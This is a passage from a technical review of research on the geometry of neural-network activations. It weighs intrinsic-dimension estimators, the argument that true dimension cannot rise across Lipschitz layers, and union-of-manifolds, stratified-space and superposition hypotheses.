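The prediction could still be true because rarity in training might give a token both an odd neighbourhood and erratic effects on the output. One could test this by taking pairs of prompts with the same meaning, matching the irregular tokens with ordinary ones of similar frequency, and comparing how much the output probabilities change within each pair. The choice of tokens would matter, because most entries in the preprint's lists are probably false alarms and would dilute any average effect.

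### Local dimension in a game-playing transformer

A small transformer that plays a video game provides more direct evidence on hidden layers. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) applied the neighbour-counting method to the activations in the first of its two transformer blocks. The model learned by reinforcement learning (from rewards and penalties) to control a figure that has to collect two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. Its inputs are colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. Curry and colleagues recorded 250 runs with different starting conditions, averaging 18 steps each, which gave about 4,500 activations, one for each image.

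They estimated the local dimension around each activation in two ways. Using all neighbours at distances between 40 and 60, they got values from 6 to 45, and some activations had too few neighbours for any estimate. Using the 50th to the 90th neighbour, at any distance, they got almost no values above 21. They preferred the second method and chose its range because the growth curves looked straightest there. They divided the estimates into four clusters: 6 to 8, 9 to 10, 11 to 13, and 14 to 21.

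Curry and colleagues conclude that the activations do not form a manifold. The spread of the estimates is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because sampling error could explain some of the spread. Even for independent points spread evenly over a flat space, a slope fitted to the 50th to 90th neighbours has a standard error of about 17 percent. If the true dimension were 10 everywhere, most estimates would fall between about 7 and 13, a range that covers most of the first three clusters. But sampling error of this size would not produce values near 20.

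Curry and colleagues looked at 20 random images from each cluster, and the images support a real difference between the clusters. Low dimensions went with simple scenes, often at the start of a game, and high dimensions went with scenes full of spotlights. The spotlights could explain this without irregular tokens, because each additional spotlight adds a position that can vary. If the network represents those positions, its activations need more dimensions when more spotlights are on the screen.

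Curry and colleagues also plotted the growth curves of eight activations, two from each cluster. In four of them the slope first falls and then rises, which a fibre bundle does not allow. They judged the curves by inspection, and the main text gives no p-values. The way they collected the data could also produce this shape. Successive images from one run are similar, so some of an activation's nearest neighbours may come from its own run and lie along a single path. Larger distances also include neighbours from other runs, which can make the slope rise. Excluding neighbours from the same run would show how much this affects the curves.

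Curry and colleagues followed two runs step by step. In both, the estimated dimension peaked around the times when the figure collected a coin, and the second peak was higher than the first. In one run, the estimate was highest when four separate spotlights were visible and dropped after two of them merged. Curry and colleagues suggest that the dimension also rises when the model has several plausible moves, but two runs are too few to distinguish this effect from that of the number of spotlights.

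Their paper includes a theorem about growth curves, which plot log count against log distance. If a curve is made of straight segments with whole-number slopes and eventually levels off, some stratified space has a point with exactly that curve. Stratified spaces can therefore account for slopes that fibre bundles cannot, but no such curve, taken at a single point, could be evidence against the hypothesis of a stratified space.

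The game model has no vocabulary and so no fixed token embeddings. Any irregularities in its activations therefore did not come from irregular tokens. The study is evidence that local dimension can vary inside a network, but not that singularities in a language model's embeddings persist.

### The claim that later layers form a manifold

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* takes the opposite view. It accepts that raw token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis but proposes that the transformer organises them into a manifold from the first layer onwards. Its central hypothesis is that, at each layer, all the activations the model can produce lie on a single smooth, compact, connected manifold of far lower dimension than the activation space.

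The hypothesis does not limit the manifold's reach or volume. GPT-2's vocabulary and context window are finite, so a layer has only finitely many possible activations, and a smooth closed curve can pass through any finite set of points. The hypothesis as stated is therefore true of GPT-2 whatever its activations are.

The paper's mathematics also conflicts with its account of the embeddings. Part of the hypothesis is that the token embeddings lie on the initial manifold, which Robinson and colleagues dispute. The paper treats each layer as a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, from one manifold to the next. Such a map preserves dimension, but the paper reports that the dimension rises and then falls across the layers. It would also preserve singularities, so a transformer of this kind could not remove any that the embeddings contain.

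In a real layer, an activation's next value also depends on the other positions in the text, so the layer is not a map of this kind. For example, if "bank" is at the same position in two texts, it enters the first layer as the same vector whether the previous word is "river" or "savings", but it leaves as a different vector in each. Activations in later layers could therefore lie on a manifold even if the token embeddings do not, but this doesn't show that they do.

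The evidence comes from six models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Each model processed passages from Wikipedia, which gave about 1,800 activations per layer, fewer than two full GPT-2 context windows would provide. The main estimator, TwoNN, uses the ratio $\mu$ of the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour to the distance to its nearest one. On a manifold of dimension $k$ with locally even density, the probability that $\mu$ exceeds a value $x$ is $x^{-k}$, which leads to the estimate

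$$\hat k = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \mu_i}.$$

In each of the six models, the highest estimated dimension in any layer after the embeddings was between 19.2 and 22.1, or 1 to 3 percent of the ambient dimension. The paper presents this as confirmation that the manifold is low-dimensional.

The formula assumes that every point has the same dimension, so it can't test whether that is true. Suppose half of the activations lie on a piece of dimension 10 and the other half on a piece of dimension 40. The average of $\log\mu$ is then $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1{10}+\tfrac1{40}\right)=0.0625$, and the estimate is 16, a dimension that no point has. (Estimators of this kind are also biased when points are few.)

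A second estimator, which averages dimensions computed at individual points, would give about 25 for the same mixture. In the six models, its peak values are 20 to 39 percent above those of TwoNN. The paper attributes the difference to a known bias in small samples. That may be right, but a layer with varying local dimension would also make the second estimate higher than TwoNN's.

The paper's other measurements don't test the hypothesis either. It finds that flat subspaces fit small neighbourhoods very closely, which it describes as a necessary condition for a smooth manifold. But the condition can hold at a singularity, such as the point where two lines cross, because both lines lie in one plane. The paper also measures the margin between the model's scores for its top two next tokens. The share of positions where this margin is below $\varepsilon$ grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$,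 as one of the paper's theorems predicts for a manifold. But almost any smooth distribution of margins that reaches down to zero would give the same result, even if the activations filled the whole space.

TwoNN could be a real test if one looked at all the ratios instead of their average. About 1.5 percent of the ratios should exceed 1.3 on a single manifold of dimension 16, compared with 3.6 percent for the mixture of dimensions 10 and 40. Among 1,800 activations, that is about 27 ratios versus 65, a large enough difference to detect if the activations come from separate texts.

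## Intrinsic dimension across layers and the argument that it is mismeasured

Most reported dimensions of hidden layers come from TwoNN and two related estimators. These estimates usually rise in a network's early layers and fall in later ones, and researchers have used this pattern to explain how networks process images and language. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension can never rise from one layer to the next, and that the estimators must therefore be measuring something else.

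### From distance ratios to a dimension

TwoNN's formula follows from a short argument about volumes. Suppose the points near $x$ are spread evenly over a flat space of dimension $d$, and the second-nearest neighbour of $x$ is at distance $r_2$. The nearest neighbour, at distance $r_1$, is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$ around $x$. The probability that it lies within $r_2/\mu$ of $x$ is the share of the ball's volume within that distance, which is $\mu^{-d}$. Therefore

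$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}, \qquad P\!\left(\log\frac{r_2}{r_1} > t\right) = e^{-dt}.$$

The distribution of the ratio does not depend on the density of the points. The logarithm of the ratio has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, so the estimated dimension is 1 divided by the average log ratio. If the average is 0.05, the estimate is $1/0.05=20$. With 10,000 independent ratios, the random error in this estimate is about 1 percent, or 0.2.

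In 20 dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is typically only 3.5 percent further away than the nearest. If the log of the ratio between these two distances averages 0.01, the estimated dimension is 100, and if it averages 0.001, the estimate is 1,000. A slight distortion of the distances can therefore greatly change a high estimate.

The Levina–Bickel estimator uses more neighbours. If $T_i$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at $x$ is

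$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right]^{-1}.$$

For $k=2$ this is TwoNN at a single point. A larger $k$ reduces the random error but requires the density to be uniform over a wider neighbourhood.

Gride compares the distance to the $2k$-th neighbour with the distance to the $k$-th. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) presents it as a way to deal with noise, which makes the estimate too high when the neighbourhoods are as small as the noise. Let $\mu$ be the ratio of the two distances. The ball that reaches to the $2k$-th neighbour contains $2k-1$ nearer ones, and the share of its volume within the distance of the $k$-th is $\mu^{-d}$. If the density is uniform, this share behaves like the median of $2k-1$ random numbers between 0 and 1. The estimate is the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios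 most likely. For $k=1$ there is only one random number, and Gride is the same as TwoNN. For large $k$ the ratio is usually close to $2^{1/d}$, the factor by which the distance must grow to double the number of neighbours in $d$ dimensions. Gride therefore roughly measures the slope of log count against log distance between the $k$-th and the $2k$-th neighbour.

Schulte and Rügamer show that TwoNN, the Levina–Bickel estimator and Gride all estimate the pointwise dimension, which is the limit of this slope as distance goes to zero. But the estimates reach that limit only as the neighbourhoods shrink to zero size. In 20 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour requires about a million times as many points.

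### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, all trained on ImageNet. For each of the seven largest categories, they recorded the activations for 500 images and estimated the dimension at several depths. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the dimension, averaged over categories, rose to between 100 and 120 about 20 to 40 percent of the way through the network, and then fell steadily.

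In the last hidden layer, estimates from about 2,000 images across all categories ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates tended to make fewer errors on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between estimate and error. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimate barely changed across layers. In a small network that had learned handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels, it rose in the second half of the network instead of falling. How the estimate changes across layers therefore depends on what the network has learned.

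Ansuini and colleagues suggested that the early layers remove irrelevant variation, such as differences in brightness, and that later layers map images onto curved manifolds of progressively lower dimension. They took the low final dimension as a sign that a network would generalise well.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a similar shape in language models but interpreted it differently. They used five open models from 2022 to 2024 (OPT, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers, 4,096 coordinates per activation and between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters. They took five sets of 10,000 passages from each of three text collections, with each passage 20 tokens long, and recorded the activation at the last token. Gride gave dimensions of the order of 10. In four of the models, the estimates peaked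 in a phase that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, this phase ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The estimates peaked again near the last layer, but this second peak was as high as the first only in OLMo.

The main peak disappeared when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, and in Pythia it grew during training. Within the peak, small classifiers trained on the activations neared their best accuracy at detecting ungrammatical or incoherent sentences, while information about sentence length was being lost. Cheng and colleagues therefore called the peak an abstraction phase, in which the model first completes a full linguistic analysis of its input. When the phase started earlier, the model tended to predict the next token better (rank correlation 0.65, $p=0.01$). But this correlation uses 15 combinations of model and text collection from only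 five models, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

Cheng and Antonello (2024) extended the account to brain data in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*. They reported that a layer's estimated dimension corresponds closely to how well its activations predict people's brain responses to language.

Rising estimates are thus a sign that the network is removing irrelevant detail in one account and constructing meaning in the other. Both accounts depend on the estimates measuring dimension.

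### Why the true dimension should not rise

A map is Lipschitz if it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed constant $L$. Doubling all coordinates is a Lipschitz map with $L=2$. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension.

Suppose the map sends $x$ to $y$. Every data point within distance $\rho$ of $x$ ends up within $L\rho$ of $y$. If $p_x(\rho)$ is the share of the data within $\rho$ of $x$, and $q_y$ is the corresponding share after the map, then $q_y(L\rho) \ge p_x(\rho)$. For small distances the logarithm of $L\rho$ is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

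$$\frac{\log q_y(L\rho)}{\log (L\rho)} \;\le\; \frac{\log p_x(\rho)}{\log\rho + \log L}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\log\rho$ goes to minus infinity and $\log L$ becomes negligible. The left side tends to the dimension at $y$ and the right side to the dimension at $x$, so the dimension at $y$ is at most the dimension at $x$.

Most components of a neural network are Lipschitz maps, including linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling and normalisation. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension of its input, so if each layer is a function of the previous one, the true dimension can only stay the same or fall with depth. Yet the estimated dimension rises in the early layers of almost every network examined. Schulte and Rügamer reproduced the rise in image networks and, with 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia. They also found it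 when they analysed image categories separately. Their proof covers data on a union of manifolds as well, because it works one point at a time.

They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms. An estimator that always returned half the true dimension would still give a profile with the right shape, so its estimates would never rise if the true dimension never did.

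### Underestimation in high dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer also show that the estimates are far too low in high dimensions. They drew 5,000 random points from balls of known dimension, and both the TwoNN and Levina–Bickel estimates fell further below the true value as the dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove the bias, and placing the ball in a space with more coordinates hardly affected it.

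The bias arises because even the nearest neighbours are far away. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1 with 5,000 points, a typical point is about 1.1 from its nearest neighbour, so it is closer to the centre than to any other point. A ball of that size around the point extends well beyond the data, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than it would if the data had no boundary. TwoNN should then return roughly 50 instead of 100, and roughly 200 instead of 1,000 for a 1,000-dimensional ball.

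Ansuini and colleagues called this bias moderate and advised readers to treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds. All the peaks in their VGG and ResNet profiles are in that range. With only 500 images per category, the true dimension could be much higher than the estimate, since 500 points from a ball of about 400 dimensions would also give an estimate near 110. The values of 12 to 25 in the last hidden layer are more reliable.

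The estimate for a ball may be too low, but it still increases with the ball's dimension. So if the data keep the same shape across layers, underestimation alone cannot make the estimated dimension rise while the true dimension falls. For that to happen, the bias must also change from layer to layer.

### A finite vocabulary has dimension zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer have a simpler argument. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many texts of finite length, and so each layer can produce only countably many activations. A countable set has dimension zero. The pointwise dimension is also zero at every activation that can occur. Each such activation has some fixed probability $c>0$, so a ball around it has probability at least $c$ however small its radius $r$, and the ratio $\log c/\log r$ goes to zero as $r$ does.

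The argument is correct, but it applies to distances too small to measure. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ texts of 20 tokens. If a text has probability $10^{-90}$, the ratio $\log c/\log r$ is still 30 at $r=10^{-3}$ and falls below 1 only when $r$ is less than $10^{-90}$. The numbers in a language model have far too few digits to represent such distances.

Schulte and Rügamer do not extend the argument to images. A stored photograph also has only finitely many possible values, but they regard this as a technical approximation to light, which varies continuously. They regard words as discrete by nature. This idealisation is reasonable, but one could make a similar one for language, as Robinson and colleagues do when they treat token embeddings as points drawn from a continuous space.

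The zero-dimension result doesn't contradict the manifold hypothesis, because a finite set of points is a manifold of dimension zero. If the true dimension is zero in every layer, any positive estimate is wrong, even if the estimates never rise across layers. Anyone who estimates a dimension of 20 from text must therefore mean something other than the pointwise dimension of the activations that can occur.

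### Whether the theorem covers transformers

Self-attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, is not a Lipschitz map if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose that in one attention head, a position holding the number $q$ attends to two others holding $t$ and $-t$. The head gives them weights proportional to $e^{qt}$ and $e^{-qt}$, so its output is $t\tanh(qt)$. Near $q=0$, a small change in $q$ changes the output by $t^2$ times as much. This factor has no upper limit as $t$ grows, so no single constant $L$ works for all inputs.

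However, $L$ does exist if $t$ cannot exceed 10. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge this exception and restrict the theorem to bounded inputs, on which self-attention is Lipschitz. The design of transformers nearly guarantees bounded inputs. In all five models Cheng and colleagues studied, a normalisation step rescales the vectors before each attention step, which keeps the inputs bounded.

Another exception is top-$k$ gating, which sends an activation only to the $k$ subnetworks with the highest scores. A tiny change in the input can change which subnetworks are selected and make the output jump. This hardly weakens the argument, because gating divides the inputs into finitely many regions, and a map that is Lipschitz within each region still cannot raise the dimension.

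A more serious problem is that the argument requires each layer's recorded activations to be a function of the previous layer's. This holds for the image networks because Ansuini and colleagues recorded complete layers, but it fails for language-model profiles that use only the last token of each text.

Like Cheng and colleagues, Schulte and Rügamer recorded only the last token's activation. As Schulte and Rügamer point out, that activation depends on every earlier position in the layer below. It is therefore not a function of the last token's activation in that layer alone. The theorem still limits its dimension, but only to that of the whole text's activations. If each token embedding could vary independently in 10 dimensions, a text of 20 tokens would have 200 dimensions. The dimension of the last token's activation would start at 10 and could rise towards 200 as attention brought in the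 other tokens, without violating the theorem.

Such a rise can be real in vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and add a classification token, whose activation Schulte and Rügamer also used. This token starts as the same vector for every image, so its dimension at the input is zero. The dimension has to rise if later layers use the token to represent continuous differences between images.

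The estimates therefore contradict the theorem for the image networks of Ansuini and colleagues, but not for the last-token profiles of language models. For those profiles, Schulte and Rügamer have to rely on the zero-dimension argument.

### Dimension at a finite scale

Defenders of the estimates can reply that any estimate measures dimension at some distance greater than zero. For example, if a long strip is 0.01 wide and has five points per unit of length, neighbouring points are about 0.1 apart. That is ten times the strip's width, so TwoNN returns a dimension close to 1. If a layer then stretches the width a hundredfold and leaves the length alone, the strip is 1 wide, with five points per unit of area and neighbouring points about 0.2 apart, and TwoNN returns a value nearer to 2. The strip is two-dimensional both before and after the stretching, which is a Lipschitz map with $L=100$,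 so the theorem holds even though the estimate has risen.

This is consistent with the proof because the effect of the $\log L$ term vanishes only in the limit. For $L=100$ and $\rho=10^{-10}$, the term still makes the right-hand side of the inequality 25 percent larger than it would otherwise be. At the distances between sampled activations, the inequality barely constrains the slope.

Ansuini and colleagues had produced such an effect on purpose. They took images of handwritten digits and brightened each one by a random amount, the same for every pixel. This stretched the data along a single direction, and the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. The true dimension can't have fallen that much, because subtracting each image's average brightness recovers the digits apart from their own average brightness, and this subtraction is a Lipschitz map, which can't raise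 dimension. A small network trained on the altered images still classified about 98 percent of new ones correctly. The estimated dimension rose and then fell across its layers, whereas the same network showed no initial rise on the original digits.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the same explanation in general form. Multiplying one coordinate of a higher-dimensional manifold by a large factor makes its measured dimension 1. If a network undoes this stretching in its first layers, the estimate rises across those layers.

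Others in this debate have already raised the issue of scale. In the reports that NeurIPS published with Ansuini and colleagues' 2019 paper, a reviewer asked how well defined intrinsic dimensions are. The reviewer suspected that the real dimension of natural objects is infinite, and that noise and sample size determine an effective one. Cheng and colleagues say that the dimension of almost any real system depends on the scale. For each model and text collection, they chose $k$ from a range where the estimate stayed roughly constant, usually around $k=32$, and found that halving or doubling $k$ changed little.

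This check covers a narrower range of distances than it seems to. Going from $k=16$ to $k=64$ uses the 16th to the 128th neighbours, but in 20 dimensions the 128th neighbour is only about 11 percent further away than the 16th. A strip that looks one-dimensional at distance 0.1 also looks one-dimensional at 0.111. The estimates could be stable over this range and still be very different at a tenth of the distance, where there are no data.

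Cheng and colleagues also compare some conditions at different values of $k$. For Llama 3 on a collection of novels, they used $k=32$ for ordinary text and $k=128$ for shuffled text. The difference in distance is again small, so it probably doesn't explain why the peak disappears in shuffled text, but a comparison of dimension at a given scale should use the same scale for both kinds of text.

The finite-scale reply justifies the estimates only as counts of the independent quantities that vary by more than the spacing between sampled points, not of all the quantities an activation encodes. The network may depend most on quantities that vary by less than this. In the altered digits, brightness dominated the distances, and the estimate mostly missed the directions containing the shapes that identify the digits.

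### Stretched directions and the spread of variance

Schulte and Rügamer looked for what drives the estimates instead. In the language models, the distances between activations grow from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distance to the first neighbour grows by about as much as the distance to the 64th, which pushes their ratio towards 1 and raises the estimated dimension. For example, if two neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, TwoNN's formula gives a dimension of 10.5. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, it gives 20.5.

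They ruled out the number of coordinates as a cause of the change, because it is 4,096 in every layer, and the average angle between activations, because it stays nearly constant across layers. The lengths of the activations do grow in step with the distances. But growth alone cannot explain the change, because multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves every ratio unchanged. The expansion has to be stronger in some directions than in others, as it is for the strip.

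To measure this, Schulte and Rügamer computed the share $p_i$ of the total variance that lies along each principal direction, and from these shares the entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

If the variance is spread equally over 100 directions, the entropy is $S=\log 100\approx4.6$. If one direction has 99 percent of the variance and the other 99 share the rest equally, $S$ is about 0.1. Across the layers of language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks, this entropy rises and falls much as the estimated dimension does. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how the variance is distributed over linear directions.

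A Lipschitz map can raise the entropy, though it cannot raise the true dimension. Stretching the narrow side of the strip raises both the entropy and TwoNN's estimate. The finite-scale reply and Schulte and Rügamer's own explanation therefore largely agree about what happens in the early layers, where directions that were short compared with the others become longer.

The two measures capture different properties, however. Ansuini and colleagues took the last hidden layer of VGG-16 and generated random points from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the activations. The two sets of points have the same entropy, apart from sampling error, because entropy depends only on the variances along the principal directions. Yet TwoNN gave a far higher dimension for the random points. That estimate also kept growing with the sample size, while the estimate for the activations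 stayed stable. TwoNN must therefore depend on something that the variances do not capture, such as curvature or clustering.

A comparison with untrained networks supports this. Ansuini and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 90 percent of the variance in each layer of VGG-16, and the count varied across layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks. The TwoNN estimates rose and then fell across layers only after training. The resemblance between entropy and estimated dimension across layers is thus evidence that something influences both, but it doesn't show that one can be reduced to the other.

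### Rising estimates and the existence of a manifold

For image networks, the theorem refutes the claim that the layer-by-layer estimates equal the dimensions of the manifolds on which the activations lie, or differ from them by a consistent bias. The estimate for the last hidden layer still correlates with accuracy on new images, and the peak in the estimates for language models still coincides with a change in what small classifiers can predict from the activations. But the explanation that a manifold gains or loses dimensions at those points needs revising.

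None of this tests whether the activations lie on a manifold. The strip is a smooth manifold with a boundary both before and after the layer stretches it, yet the estimate rises. The same stretching would also raise the estimate for two crossing strips, which are not a manifold. The theorem holds for any data distribution with a pointwise dimension, so an estimate that conflicts with it must be wrong, whatever the shape of the data. An estimate that never rises across layers would not be evidence for a manifold either.

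Schulte and Rügamer propose a minimum requirement for future estimators: their estimates should not increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This follows from the theorem for complete layers, but an estimator that met the requirement for the classification token of a vision transformer would be wrong. No estimator that uses only distances between finitely many points can meet the requirement on every data set. For example, five points per unit of length on a strip 0.01 wide could equally have come from a slightly wavy curve. To tell the strip from the curve, a researcher would need many more points or a limit on how sharply the curve may bend.

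## Unions of manifolds and stratified spaces as weaker hypotheses

### What the weaker hypotheses forbid

A circle and a separate sphere do not form a single manifold, because the circle has dimension 1 and the sphere has dimension 2. They fit the union-of-manifolds hypothesis, under which data lie on several connected manifolds that never touch and may differ in dimension. Two separate circles fit both hypotheses, since a manifold may have several pieces as long as they share a dimension. Evidence that data fall into separate pieces therefore counts against a single manifold only if the pieces differ in dimension.

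In a union of separate manifolds, the pieces cannot touch, so the dimension cannot change within a connected piece. In a stratified space, pieces can touch, but the edge of each piece may contain only pieces of lower dimension. The lollipop satisfies this rule if we count the joint and the free end of the stick as pieces of dimension 0, the rest of the stick and rim as pieces of dimension 1, and the inside of the disc as a piece of dimension 2.

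Even a stratified space can't be a fractal. The Cantor set, for example, is what remains of a line segment after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining segment, and so on without end. It contains no segment and no isolated point, so no part of it is a manifold.

| Source of the data | Single manifold | Union of separate manifolds | Stratified space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate circles | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
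| A circle and a separate sphere | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Three rays from one point | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Cantor set | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The table is about the continuous source of the data. A finite sample from the Cantor set consists of separate points, so it is consistent with all three hypotheses.

### Separate classes of images

In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) tested the union hypothesis on image pixels, not on a network's activations. They conjectured that each class of images roughly forms its own connected piece. One can gradually deform a handwritten 2 into any other 2, but the halfway stages between a 2 and an 8 are neither digit.

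Their test for separate pieces uses generators, networks that turn random noise into images. They prove that a continuous generator whose noise comes from a connected region produces a connected set of images. A single generator therefore can't reproduce two separate pieces without also producing something in between. They trained one generator on each whole data set and then one on each class, with the same total amount of computation. Several generators have more parameters than one, so as a control they also trained generators on random groups of images. The table gives their scores on a standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better:

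| Data set | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

The generators for single classes clearly did best on three data sets. On SVHN the random groups did best, although the class generators did better when Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with another type of generator. On CIFAR-100 the class generators did far worse, which they attribute to having only 500 images per class. In support, they say that a single generator given the class label as an extra input outperforms the ordinary one on CIFAR-100, but in their table it scored 206.0 against 145.0, where lower is better. Ten generators trained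 on ten clusters of CIFAR-100 images scored 134.3, which supports the explanation better.

The class generators' advantage is weaker evidence for separate pieces than it seems, although finding no advantage anywhere would have counted against separate pieces. If a long, connected strip were cut into ten consecutive segments, each segment would be simpler than the whole, so ten generators might beat one even though the strip has no gaps. The random groups don't control for this, because each one spans the whole strip. One could check by dividing images from a single generator into compact clusters and repeating the comparison, since Brown and colleagues' own theorem implies that those images form a connected set.

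The union hypothesis differs from the single-manifold hypothesis only in allowing different dimensions, so it is more important to compare dimensions across classes. Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class with the Levina–Bickel estimator and said that similar estimates would support a single manifold. The estimates ranged widely across classes in five of six data sets, with SVHN again the exception. They also re-estimated each dimension from random subsets of the class. Except on SVHN, the estimates varied much less between subsets than between classes, so chance does not explain the wide ranges in the other five data sets.

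But subsets can't reveal a bias that affects every estimate for a class. In a later experiment, Brown and colleagues produced images of golden retrievers with a generator that has 120 input numbers, and the estimated dimension was 22. When they set all but one of the inputs to zero, the estimate was 3, although the true dimension was at most 1. For the two sets combined, the estimate was 5. Classes with the same true dimension could therefore have different estimates, for example because one is more sharply curved.

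Brown and colleagues also tried to use the differences in dimension by giving each class's generator as many noise inputs as the class's estimated dimension. They compared these matched generators with generators that all had the same number of inputs. The matched generators scored 74.5 on MNIST, where the others scored 76.9, and 92.4 on SVHN, where the others scored 87.7. Matching gave no consistent gain overall. Brown and colleagues call this a partially negative result and suggest that the differences between classes are too small to matter. Matching did help with the retriever images, where the estimates were 22 and 3.

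### Dimension within a single class

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not cover a dimension that varies within one connected piece. Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, looked for such variation inside single classes. For each image they computed $m$, the average of the $k-1$ log ratios in the Levina–Bickel formula, which is 1 divided by the estimated dimension. As with TwoNN, on a $d$-dimensional manifold with even density these log ratios are exponential with mean $1/d$, so each has variance $1/d^2$. The average of $k-1$ of them has variance $1/((k-1)d^2)$, so

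$$I_k = \frac{(k-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)}{(\mathrm{mean}\ m)^2} \approx 1,$$

whatever the value of $d$. If half of the images had dimension 10 and half had dimension 40, $I_{100}$ would be 37. For dimensions 10 and 11 it would be about 1.2.

As a control, Wang and Wang computed $I_{100}$ for random points on ellipsoids of several dimensions and got values close to 1. Every class they tested from the six data sets had a value well above 1. Unlike a fit, this comparison could have favoured the manifold hypothesis, because the classes could also have had values close to 1.

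An artificial example suggests one cause. Wang and Wang drew a rectangle and a disc, each set by one number, so the images form a connected family of dimension at most 2. When the disc hides the rectangle, only the disc's number affects the image, and the dimension falls to 1. About 27 percent of the images had an estimated dimension below 1.5, and $I_{100}$ was 17.25.

Uneven density also raises $I_k$. For CIFAR-100, 100 neighbours are a fifth of the class, so the density would have to be nearly constant across a fifth of the class's images to avoid this. The ellipsoids had as many points as the classes but no clusters. The high values therefore rule out a constant dimension combined with a smooth density at that scale, but real variation in dimension is only one possible explanation.

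Wang and Wang propose instead that image data lie near CW complexes, spaces made of finitely many pieces glued together along their edges. They prove that a network with ReLU activation functions, which replace negative numbers with zero, turns any smooth distribution over its whole input space into one that satisfies this hypothesis. They consider this an advantage because image generators can then learn such data. But it also means that the activations of a ReLU network with smoothly distributed inputs satisfy the hypothesis regardless of what the network has learned, so the hypothesis can be false for them only if it also limits the number or dimension of the pieces.

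### Why superposition predicts several pieces

Superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect activations to form several pieces. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that represent more features than they have neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) lists two assumptions behind superposition, that there are more features than neurons and that only a few features are active at a time. Under these assumptions, an activation is approximately a sum of a few feature directions with nonnegative weights.

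Suppose a network has three features that never occur together. Every activation is then a non-negative multiple of one of three directions, so the activations lie on three rays that start at the same point. Removing a point from the middle of a curve splits the curve around it into two parts, but removing the shared endpoint of the rays leaves three. The rays therefore don't form a manifold, whatever the angles between them. The shared endpoint is singular because the features exclude each other. If they could occur together with any non-negative weights, the activations would fill a region shaped like the corner of a solid cube, which is a manifold with corners.

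*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) gives the general version, in which up to $k$ features are active at once. Each set of active features contributes a cone of all positively weighted sums of their directions. For $k=2$ the cones are flat wedges, and each feature's ray is an edge of one wedge for every feature it can pair with. With three or more such partners, the wedges meet along the ray like pages along the spine of a book. The union of these cones is a stratified space, although the paper calls it a manifold.

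Whether the data show the meeting point depends on how often features are weakly active. If an active feature always has a weight of at least 1, the three rays become three separate pieces, and the union-of-manifolds hypothesis is true. The same can happen with curved concepts. In the synthetic benchmark of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, each data point is a noisy sum of points from a few of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Without noise, a data point whose only active shape is a circle lies on a loop, while a point with no active shape would lie at the loop's centre, which is not on the loop. Superposition therefore predicts varying dimension more firmly than it predicts singularities.

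The hypothesis can also exclude a great deal once it specifies how many features there are and how many can be active at once. With 1,000 features and at most 10 active at once, the cones all share the same 1,000 directions, so they can't follow the data freely even though there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of ten features, far more than the number of points in any data set. For a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, the best ten of any 1,000 directions chosen beforehand almost always account for less than 5 percent of its squared length. If ten directions per activation accounted for 90 percent on fresh text, the activations would be nothing like random vectors. A single flat subspace of ten dimensions could account for as much, so a researcher would also have to show that one subspace of that size does much worse.

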